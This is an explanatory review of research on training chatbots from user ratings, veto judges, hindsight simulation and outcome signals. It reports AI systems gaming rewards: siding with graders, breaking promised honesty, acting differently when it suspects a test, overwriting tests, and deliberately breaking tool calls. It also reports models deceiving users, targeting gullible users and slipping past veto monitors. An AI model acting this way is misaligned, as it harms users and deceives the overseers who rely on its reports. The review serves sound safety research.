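A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

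They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences between other parties changed little. The clearest result came from a task in which the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership preferred honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents reversed those preferences. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap between the two rates grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

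This is a serious warning for anyone who plans to replace users with a better judge, but it comes from a different setting. The o3 run mostly involved tasks with checkable answers, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. They suggest a model might follow rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about its grader only in tasks that resemble its training. They did not test a chatbot trained on thumbs ratings or clinicians' judgements.

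Højmark and colleagues' work also raises a doubt about Evaluation-Conditioned Training, which depends on the model adjusting its behaviour to a description of its evaluator. A strong reward-seeker might do very well under a label describing a strict evaluator, but the label might stop working if the deployed chatbot stopped believing it. They chose to teach beliefs through documents because a capable model may disbelieve a grader's preference stated in a prompt, or treat the statement as a test. They show models doing the latter, including GPT-5.5, which noticed the contrast between grader and user and wrote code to suit the user because it thought it was being tested.

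In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding on OLMo 3, an open model, but found no more reward-seeking after the training stage that rewards checkable answers than before it. So reinforcement learning does not always have this effect, and the amount or variety of training may matter.

Expert ratings may also reinforce traits that the experts didn't mean to reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a very small simulated model earned reward only for a hidden quality of its answers. A trait that the reward ignored still became more common if it tended to accompany that quality, and less common if it tended to be absent from answers that had it. The paper tracks these changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait spreads from its covariance with reproductive success. Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 1 has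 the same form, with the exponential of the reward in place of reproductive success, and it applies to clinicians' ratings as much as to users'. If the answers that clinicians prefer also tend to be longer or more cautious, training will make the chatbot longer-winded and more cautious, whether or not any clinician wanted that.

Reward-seeking can spread in the same way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The blog post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its simple mathematical model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

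If that hypothesis is right, chatbot developers face a trade-off. Using clinicians for health questions, programmers for code and a rubric for everything else should produce better ratings in each area than users would. But it also gives the model several graders with different tastes, which might encourage it to work out what each grader likes. Nobody has shown this effect in a chatbot trained on people's ratings. Højmark and colleagues' method could test for it, using documents to teach one copy of the chatbot that its raters reward reassurance while users want candour, and another copy the opposite.

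## Letting a second judge veto the user's ratings

Replacing users with other raters loses information that only the user has, such as whether an answer solved their problem. A veto keeps the user's ratings, but a second model, the veto model, removes conversations in which it judges the chatbot did harm. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot that urged them to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant, the veto model should remove that conversation before the chatbot trains on it.

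Williams and colleagues expected a veto to work in nearly all their simulated settings, but it worked much less well than that. A veto looks like a simple safeguard because recognising clearly bad behaviour should be easier than ranking good answers.

### What the model learned from simulated users

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that already had safety training and rarely gave harmful answers. Another model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers labelled the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both with KTO, and collected new conversations from the updated chatbot. They stopped when the ratings levelled off.

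| Setting | What the simulated user rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a habit such as gambling, drinking or theft | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Hearing of no errors, although the booking tool always failed out of the user's sight | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if it had not tried |
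| Advice on actions | The chat after the user had tried something harmful and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Answers that matched the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction wanted reassurance about selling the pharmacy's medication to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan a kind of temporary loan and advised her on keeping the theft unnoticed. Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Some habits carried over to other settings, and a model trained only on advice conversations consistently lied about bookings.

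### When only 2% of users are gameable

In these first runs, every simulated user was a *gameable user*, someone a chatbot can lead into giving harmful or false answers good ratings. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a hard truth, so the researchers repeated the therapy-talk training with a mixed population. The chatbot's notes described some users as gullible or dependent on it, and these users gave high ratings when it encouraged the habit. The notes described the rest as independent, and those users preferred the chatbot to discourage the habit.

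Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and behaved normally with everyone else. It treated the gameable users about as badly as when they made up a much larger share of users. Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of gameable ratings matters more than their share, which is consistent with Hillel and colleagues' results on hostile ratings. If a company collected three million ratings a week, 2% would be 60,000 ratings.

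The model could target gameable users even when its notes didn't mention gullibility. In one test, half the users were gameable, and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users whose notes described them as gullible. In another test, there were no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Removing personal details from a chatbot's memory would therefore make targeting less precise but would not prevent it.

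### Mixing in safety data

Before testing vetoes, the researchers tried adding ordinary safety training to every round. They took two public collections of human comparisons, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and counted each preferred answer as a thumbs-up and each rejected answer as a thumbs-down. This reduced harm slightly in some settings, but most of the harmful behaviour remained even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

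The labels may be part of the reason. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked both collections with GPT-4o-mini, which rated 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe. The annotators had marked the safer of two answers, and often both were harmful. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were rated safe, because "rejected" there often meant less helpful. Only 11.8% of all the pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

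KTO learns from single answers rather than comparisons, so the conversion to thumbs probably counted many harmful answers as good examples. Cleaner data might have worked better, although Williams and colleagues did not test this. But general safety data also lacks the cues that identify gameable users, so a model trained on it could learn to be careful with strangers and still encourage someone whose notes describe them as dependent.

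### Four kinds of veto

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the veto model and tried four versions:

- *Generic prompt.* The veto model answered yes or no to whether the chatbot's replies had been harmful, problematic and inappropriate.
- *Written principles.* The veto model checked the replies against a long list of rules, covering matters such as honesty, privacy, manipulation and medical advice.
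- *Five-point score.* The veto model rated harm from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the possible ratings by their probabilities and discarded any conversation above 2. If the model gave a 70% chance to 1 and a 30% chance to 5, the average would be 2.2 and the conversation would go, even though the likeliest rating was "harmless".
- *Negative examples.* This version used the generic prompt, but added vetoed conversations to the thumbs-down data instead of discarding them.

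Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best across the four settings. The five-point score and the negative examples each had some advantage, but combining them did not produce the sum of their gains.

In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but under all four versions the model learned to steer users away from booking at all. In one example, a user who wanted to fly to Bali had mentioned a worry about monkeys at the temples. After the flight search failed, the model planned in its private reasoning to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys, and left out the error. A user would eventually notice a missing booking, but might never realise that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip to hide an error.

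### Why harmful behaviour survived the veto

In therapy and political conversations, the ones the veto model let through were much less harmful than the chatbot's average output, and by the end of training it was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. The chatbot still became extremely harmful because it learned from the mildly harmful conversations that passed.

Suppose a user wants reassurance about a weekend of gambling. One reply explains the risks and gets a rating of 3. Another sympathises, leaves out the risks and gets a 5. A third urges the user to bet and would get a 9, but the second judge vetoes it. Training on the first two replies still teaches the model to warn less and reassure more, and a model that goes further in that direction will urge the user to bet, even though it never trained on the third reply.

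Williams and colleagues conclude that removing every harmful example may not be enough if users consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable answers. One possible remedy, which they did not test, is to subtract a graded harm score from the rating. If users rated a frank reply 3 and a less frank one 5, and the judge gave them harm scores of 1 and 2, subtracting three points per unit of harm would leave 0 and −1, and the franker reply would win. This would need a judge that can detect small differences in harm.

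In booking and advice, the veto model missed much of the harm, and problematic conversations were still common among those it passed. It missed harm in booking even though the researchers showed it the failed tool call and told it that the user could not see the call and that hiding an error was an example of deception.

A developer could also run the same judge on a live product and block bad replies before users see them. That would have stopped most of the harm in therapy talk and politics, but not the steering in booking or the one-sided advice.

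Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not help a judge much either. Williams and colleagues had one trained model write out its reasons before replying to therapy users, and it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. In an extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and the model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 answers.

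### Why standard tests missed the change

The researchers ran the trained models on two public sycophancy tests and one toxicity test. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. The other checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to like it.

Scores rose a little for the models trained on therapy talk and politics when all users were gameable. When only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the therapy model scored the same as the original. The advice model even became less sycophantic on these tests as its advice got worse. Mixing in safety data improved the therapy model's scores without making it less harmful to the users it targeted. A company testing a new version on general prompts could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safer.

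### How far the simulations can be trusted

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic, since real booking tools do not always fail and people who try something harmful do not always enjoy it. Their simulated users were also language models instructed to prefer certain answers. The experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted harm if some users rate this way, but they do not measure how many real users do.

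Real conversations offer some indirect evidence. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 of the Claude conversations they studied. This is well below 2%, but it would still be 10,000 of three million rated conversations if vulnerable people rated as often as others. Vulnerable users aren't necessarily gameable, though, and some may give low ratings to replies that encourage them.

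Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, rebuilt three of the four settings, leaving out booking. They trained 11 open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of gameable and other users, and measured how much more harmfully each model treated the gameable ones. Larger models were much less harmful in therapy talk, but exploited gameable users more in advice and politics.

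The researchers traced the difference to the settings. In therapy talk, the chatbot's instructions cast it as a therapist and openly described the user's vulnerability, and larger models responded to these signals with more care. In advice and politics, the model had to infer which users were gameable from their writing style, such as a validation-seeking tone, and larger models were better at that too. Today's chatbots are far more capable than these models and often have to make such inferences, so the results for advice and politics may be more relevant, though the study included no model above 14 billion parameters.

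The training method also made a difference. Williams and colleagues, using KTO, picked the highest-rated conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same prompt, which mostly reinforces what the model already tends to write. Earlier safety training therefore gave some protection, because the models seldom produced harmful answers to reinforce. Two 7-billion-parameter models without that safety training became about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models.

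### Would a better judge fix the veto?

GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model in 2024, and judges have improved a great deal since. Eshuijs and colleagues compared a newer judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with three human raters, though they did not test a veto. The judge ranked replies by harm about as consistently as a person did, but it scored them too leniently. On a five-point scale, it gave the average therapy reply 1.7 and the average advice reply 2.5, while the humans gave them 2.1 and 3.3. A veto on everything above 2 would pass the average therapy reply if it used the judge's score, but reject it if it used the humans'. A developer could correct for this by checking a sample by hand and lowering the cut-off.

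Subtle manipulation is harder to recognise. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 as a judge of replies from a small model, which had been prompted to be manipulative in some cases. Given one manipulative reply and one ordinary reply at random, the judge would give the manipulative one the higher score about 85% of the time. A judge this accurate is useful for finding suspicious conversations, but it would miss many manipulative replies in a training set of millions.

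Stronger models seem harder to fool. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that a model trained against a judge with 3 billion parameters learned tricks such as rambling and repeating earlier lines. Filters stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, whose cost and rate limits had ruled it out for training. A company can afford a better judge than an academic team can, though perhaps not for every rated conversation.

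Using several judges may not help if they make the same mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) found a blind spot that safety judges share, and argues for audits that do not rely on those judges. The standard a judge applies also matters. Sharma and colleagues tested a large preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that take over the user's judgement. This had little effect on how common such replies were, so a general standard of harmlessness may overlook this kind of people-pleasing.

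The closest test of an ideal judge comes from coding. The blog post *Steering RL Training* describes experiments in which a model with 4 billion parameters could pass programming tasks by overwriting the tests. With no safeguard, it cheated on 79% of tasks. The researchers then either discarded the answers a monitor flagged, as a veto does, or gave them a lower reward. When the monitor was always right, the cheating rate stayed near zero with the lower reward and was 0.9% with discarding. Correct answers that also tried to overwrite the tests still earned full reward, and those attempts became more common.

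With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, two of the three runs that discarded answers ended in widespread cheating, while the penalty still protected against it. The judge was right only about half the time during training, mostly because it flagged honest answers. In one failed run, it discarded almost everything, so the few cheating answers it missed had a large influence on what remained. The model's answers had also grown much longer, and the judge was worse at checking long ones.

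Penalties can also fail if they are too small. In one run, the monitor missed 10% of cheating answers. A missed answer earned 3.5 points and a caught one 0.5, so cheating earned 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. A larger penalty would have reversed this, but it would also have taken more points from honest answers that the monitor flagged by mistake.

These results suggest that a developer with a weak judge should penalise vetoed conversations instead of discarding them, although Williams and colleagues' negative examples were not clearly better than their other vetoes. The coding results also suggest that a very accurate judge would remove most of the problem. This may not hold for chatbots, because overwriting a test is clearly wrong, while harm in conversation comes in degrees and leaves many borderline replies for the model to learn from.

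## Rating answers after seeing simulated consequences

Both a veto model and the user judge a conversation as it stood when it ended. The user has to guess how the advice will turn out, often from the chatbot's own answer, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by making a bad choice sound good.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking people to rate an answer after they have seen its consequences. Exposing people to the real results of bad advice would be slow and often unethical, so their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), simulates those results. The published version of the paper, *RLHS*, appeared in *Findings of ACL 2026*.

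### From conversation to rating

The method has five steps, which are easiest to follow with a shopping assistant:

1. A customer tells the chatbot what they need, and the chatbot gives advice.
2. The customer decides to buy one of the products or nothing.
3. A *world model*, a language model that predicts what happens next, produces the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needed. Its prompt can leave out the conversation, so nothing the chatbot wrote can change its prediction.
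4. The customer rates the chatbot, knowing both the conversation and the outcome.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these ratings.

Liang and colleagues used two standard algorithms for the last step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which a reward model scores the chatbot's new answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

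### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, including their beliefs, and let $s$ be the facts, such as a television's real resolution. $EU(s,z)$ is the benefit a customer in state $z$ can expect from their actions when the facts are $s$, summed over the next $N$ steps, with later steps counting for less.

An immediate rating reflects the *foresight value*:

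$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s,z)\right]$$

Here $b$ is the customer's belief about the facts, so the foresight value is the benefit the customer expects. A hindsight rating reflects the *hindsight value*:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\left[EU(s,z)\right]$$

$P$ is the world model's estimate of the facts, and $w$ is the information it has, which excludes the conversation.

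The chatbot's answer changes $z$. In the foresight formula, $z$ affects both what the customer does and what they believe the result will be, so a chatbot can raise the value by creating false hopes, even if the customer's choice is poor. In the hindsight formula, $z$ affects only what the customer does. That influence must remain, because advice is useful only if it changes decisions.

### A television that isn't 8K

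A buyer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. Liang and colleagues score a purchase as 1 if the product has the required feature, −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing as 0. If a false assurance about one set leaves the buyer 95% sure it is 8K, the buyer expects a benefit of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 from buying it.

| Chatbot's answer | Buyer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
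|---|---|---|---|
| "The first set is 8K" (false) | Buys it | 0.90 | −1 |
| "None of these sets is 8K" (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that 20% of the chatbot's answers make the false claim before training, and that the reward equals the values in the table. At an optimisation pressure of $\beta = 2$, training on foresight value would raise the share of false answers to about 60%, while training on hindsight value would cut it to about 3%.

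Liang and colleagues saw both behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, an open model from Meta. After training on immediate ratings, it listed two TVs as 8K when none of the TVs was. After hindsight training, it correctly told the customer that no TV met the requirement.

### Results with simulated customers

The researchers tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Every item had a price and eight attributes, and its description marked each attribute as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot could read the description, but the customer could not see the feature they cared about and had to ask the chatbot about it.

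A larger open model, Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customer. It consulted chatbots in two stores, decided what to buy and picked the store that had served it better. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each of two chatbots, one built on Llama-2 and one on Llama-3, and used 10,000 of each set for training. In the baseline, the same simulated customer gave its preference before it learned the outcome. Neither version used ratings from real people.

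These are the shopping results for Llama-2, with satisfaction ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. In *partial hindsight*, the customer learns only limited information about the outcome, such as whether the item they bought has the feature. In *oracle hindsight*, the customer gets all the outcome information.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
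| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Training on immediate ratings produced nearly perfect satisfaction but left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Utility fell further with PPO than with DPO, probably because PPO keeps trying new answers while DPO learns from a fixed set. RLHS, which trains on ratings given after seeing simulated consequences, made utility positive with both algorithms. It also improved utility over training on immediate ratings in the restaurant and course settings.

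Partial hindsight can still reward a chatbot for leaving out information. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. The customer got the racks and so saw no reason to complain, despite paying $180 more than necessary. The purchase scored 0.81 on the researchers' measure, which divides the cheapest suitable price by the price paid when price matters.

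A chatbot that wrongly persuades a customer to buy nothing is even harder to catch, because the customer may never learn that a suitable product was available. The models in Williams and colleagues' booking simulation learned a similar behavior, talking users out of booking to hide a failed search.

### The test with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each one a shopping scenario. Half used a version of Llama-3 8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used a version trained with partial hindsight. Participants read that they needed a certain feature, chose questions from a short menu and received answers the model had written in advance. They decided whether to buy the product and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. All participants rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product,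 which is the choice used to calculate the *regret rate*.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users gave the two chatbots almost the same immediate ratings, so a company that compared them only at the end of a conversation would have had no reason to prefer the honest one, which was trained with RLHS. After users learned the outcome, their ratings stayed level for the RLHS chatbot and fell by more than a point for the other. Immediate ratings also correlated with true utility across conversations for the RLHS chatbot, but not significantly for the other.

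The difference is large, but it comes from only ten scenarios, with ten people per model in each, and everyone in a group chose from the same prepared answers. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings gave false information in eight of the ten scenarios and the RLHS chatbot in none. The gap might have been smaller with ten other scenarios. The purchases were also imaginary, and the study took most people about five minutes, so they lost nothing if the outcome was disappointing.

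### Whether the model loses track of the truth

A chatbot that wrongly calls a television 8K might be confused, or it might have the right information and give a different answer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined which was happening in the models trained on immediate ratings. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

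For the cheapest of three products in each scenario, the researchers varied what Llama-3 knew about the feature the customer wanted and recorded how often the chatbot claimed that the product had that feature.

| What the chatbot knew | Claims before training | Claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

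To measure the model's belief, they asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to the answer. Their *Bullshit Index* is

$$BI = 1 - |r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between this probability and the model's yes-or-no claim to the customer. A score near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and a score near 1 means that they have little to do with each other. Systematic lying also scores near 0, because a liar's claims depend on the truth even though they reverse it. Training raised the index by 0.285. The model's beliefs changed much less than its claims, so the main fault was that it stopped reporting what it knew. If so, better feedback could correct the behaviour without having to teach the model any new facts.

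The study also tracked *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became much more frequent after training, and each instance lowered the customer's utility by about 0.89, up from about 0.49 before. Unsupported claims lowered utility by 0.53 after training, about the same as before. The kind of detector an agreement penalty needs may miss paltering, since each sentence is true. A hindsight rating can catch it if the omitted fact affects the outcome.

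The paltering figures come from a model that acted as judge. People found the categories hard to apply and barely agreed with one another beyond chance, though the judge matched their majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time. The four types of misleading language that the study tracked also rose much less outside shopping, by about 8% to 10% in 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, compared with 27% to 58% in the shopping test.

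### A small effect on agreement

Liang and colleagues also ran their shopping-trained models on general tests the models had not been trained for. One of these, from the TrustLLM collection, measures how much a model's answers shift when the user states a different preference (lower scores are better). The unmodified Llama-3 scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the RLHS version 0.667. RLHS reduced sycophancy by only 0.018 from the starting model, and the gap between the two kinds of training was 0.033.

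RLHS helped more with factual accuracy. On TrustLLM's question-answering test for false information, the unmodified model scored 0.41, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.38 and the RLHS version 0.52. This makes sense given the training data, in which simulated customers wanted a product feature but had no opinion about whether a particular television had it. The chatbot learned not to invent good news, which is one kind of people-pleasing, but got little practice telling users they were wrong. Training on conversations in which the customer starts with a false belief would be a fairer test of RLHS against sycophancy.

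### Why shopping suits the method

Hindsight can help most in cases like the shopping test, where the customer could not see the feature before rating and could check it with certainty afterwards. An immediate rating already includes much of the outcome when a user can test an answer at once, for example by running code. If the outcome is open to dispute, as with feedback on a poem, the world model may have nothing definite to show.

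Luck also matters more outside shopping. Suppose a user puts their savings into a friend's restaurant because the chatbot encouraged it, and such restaurants succeed 20% of the time. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, the encouragement scores −0.6 on average, but one simulated outcome in five would make it look wise. A developer can reduce this noise by simulating many outcomes, but that multiplies the computation needed. People also differ in how much risk they can bear, and Liang and colleagues suggest simulating outcomes with a model of the individual user.

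### Simulated people who are too hard to mislead

The training needs a simulated customer who believes the chatbot, acts on its answer and is disappointed. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people in ten shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The model chose the same store as the human majority in all ten and made the same purchase decisions 95% of the time. But a model that agrees with the majority only 80% of the time would still have about an 11% chance of matching it in all ten scenarios. Comparing the model with the majority also leaves out the few unusual users who might be easiest to exploit.

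A model can easily play a shopper, because it cannot know the hidden features of an invented television. It may do worse at playing someone with a mistaken belief about a subject it knows well. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) asked models to act as students with specific misconceptions and then gave them feedback. Feedback aimed at the student's misconception changed the models' answers little more than feedback that did not address it. After any feedback, the models tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem afresh.

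A hindsight rating could miss harm if the simulated user knows more than the real one. If a chatbot recommends antibiotics for flu, a simulated patient who knows that antibiotics don't work on viruses might ignore the advice. The simulation would then show no harm, and the chatbot would lose no reward for the bad answer, even though a real patient might have followed it.

### When the simulator shares the chatbot's mistakes

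Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model don't reward people-pleasing, because they don't depend on what the chatbot writes. In the restaurant example, suppose the world model wrongly estimates a 30% chance of success. Encouraging the user to invest is then worth −0.4 and advising against it is worth 0, however good the chatbot makes the plan sound.

The argument covers manipulation but not a world model that mistakenly overestimates the chance of success. If the world model wrongly puts that chance at 60%, encouragement is worth 0.2, and training will reinforce it every time. This mistake is most likely when the world model and the chatbot come from the same company or learned from the same data, because they may then be overconfident about the same things.

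One experiment comes close to testing this by replacing the large world model with Llama-2, the same small model being trained. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large world model and −0.71 for immediate ratings. A weak simulator that resembles the chatbot can therefore still be useful. But the outcomes were facts about products, on which the simulator and the chatbot had no shared misconception to reinforce. Nobody has run the same comparison on medical or financial advice.

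### Harm that is emotional, slow or unnoticed

An earlier version of *RLHS* explicitly states the key assumption that the chatbot's output does not affect how the world behaves. For example, a television has the same resolution whatever the chatbot writes about it. The assumption is much less plausible when the conversation itself does the harm, such as by feeding a delusion or making a lonely user more dependent on the chatbot. A world model can simulate such harm only if it is given the conversation, which opens it to the chatbot's influence again.

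Hindsight ratings can miss harm that develops slowly. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rating can miss when the simulation covers only $N$ steps. As a share of the largest possible difference between two answers, the limit is $\gamma^{N+1}$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a ten-step simulation misses at most 31%, and a fifty-step simulation at most 0.5%. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, which gives the future more weight, fifty steps can still miss up to 60%. The result of a purchase appears within one or two steps, but growing dependence might take hundreds to show. The researchers acknowledge that a single simple query to the world model may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

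Hindsight ratings also depend on the rater recognising the harm. In a study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found two relevant groups of about 50 cases each. People in the first group sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners, relatives or love interests, and often regretted it immediately. Hindsight ratings would work well for them. People in the second group came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them still held the belief and expressed no regret, so they might rate Claude's answers just as favourably after the damage as before it. The study could detect regret only within the same conversation, so some of these people may have changed their minds later.

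A simulation could go further and tell the rater that the theory was false. The rater would then no longer share the user's beliefs, so the method would be closer to using an independent rater and would also need someone who knows the truth.

### Simulating reactions instead of results

No outside group appears to have replicated RLHS, extended it to other kinds of advice or reported a failure. Developers are building better simulators, but some predict what users will like rather than what will happen to them. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that predicts how individual users will engage with content, including the comments they will write, and uses it to guide the training of another model. On average, it predicted engagement better than a general-purpose model many times its size, and it improved further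 when given up to 150 of a user's past interactions. A chatbot developer who used such predictions as a reward would be training on a forecast of the user's immediate rating, which would still favor good news.

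## Training on what happened after the conversation

A developer with a deployed product can find some real consequences in its own records instead of simulating them all. Outcome signals turn these records into rewards. If a programmer deletes ten lines of code an hour after a coding assistant suggested them, the deletion shows a fault that an immediate rating would not have captured.

### What developers can record

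| Signal | What the developer records | Delay | How one answer gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User kept the code | How much of the suggestion is still in the file | Minutes to weeks, as the developer chooses | Search the file for the suggested text |
| Support problem stayed solved | Whether the customer returns with the same problem | Days to weeks | Link the two cases, then credit the last answer or the whole conversation |
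| User complained | A dissatisfied message after the answer | Seconds to hours | Usually blame the answer just before the complaint |
| Later survey | What the person did and how they feel about it | Weeks | Credit the whole conversation, if the person remembers it |

It is hardest to tell which answer caused the outcome when a conversation is long. Suppose a support chatbot gives ten answers and one of them causes the problem to return. If the developer marks down all ten, training penalises nine sound answers. These errors even out only over many conversations, because sound answers also appear in conversations that end well.

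Outcomes also vary for reasons unrelated to the answer. If a better answer raised the chance that a problem stays solved from 70% to 75%, a developer would need about 1,250 conversations with each kind of answer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Copilot's move from acceptance to retained code

GitHub's Copilot suggests code as programmers type. GitHub originally optimised it for the highest possible acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that users accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company therefore began to optimise also for *accepted and retained characters*, the amount of suggested text that users accept and then leave in place.

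The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose one model makes 100 suggestions of 5 characters each, and users accept 40 and keep them all. Another makes 100 suggestions of 60 characters each, and users accept 25 and keep 20. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, 40% to 25%, but it leaves only 200 characters in the code, while the second leaves 1,200.

GitHub reported that a new model delivered 20% more accepted and retained characters, with a 12% higher acceptance rate. The model also responded with 35% less delay, which may account for part of the gain, since programmers don't need a suggestion for a line they have already typed. GitHub did not publish how long text must remain to count as retained. It still shows customers the acceptance rate on their usage dashboard.

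GitHub uses retained characters to compare models in live A/B tests, where different users get different versions. GitHub says that in reinforcement learning it instead rewards code that is valid, relevant and helpful. An early version of that training produced overlong completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary. Rewarding retained characters directly could encourage the same padding, because programmers may not bother to delete harmless comments.

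### Training Composer on live use

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, puts users' reactions directly into the reward. It first did this with Tab, a model that predicts the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training Tab on the suggestions that users accept and reject, with over 400 million requests a day. Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands to complete a whole request.

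*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into reward signals, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. The short cycle keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour. Data from older versions would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy and needs large batches.

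In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. Latency fell by 10.3%, which may also have pleased users. Cursor gave no margins of error for these figures.

### How Composer gamed the signal

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

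If success scores 1 point and failure scores −1, an honest attempt by Composer with a 30% chance of success scores −0.4 on average. A broken call scores 0, so training favours the broken call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

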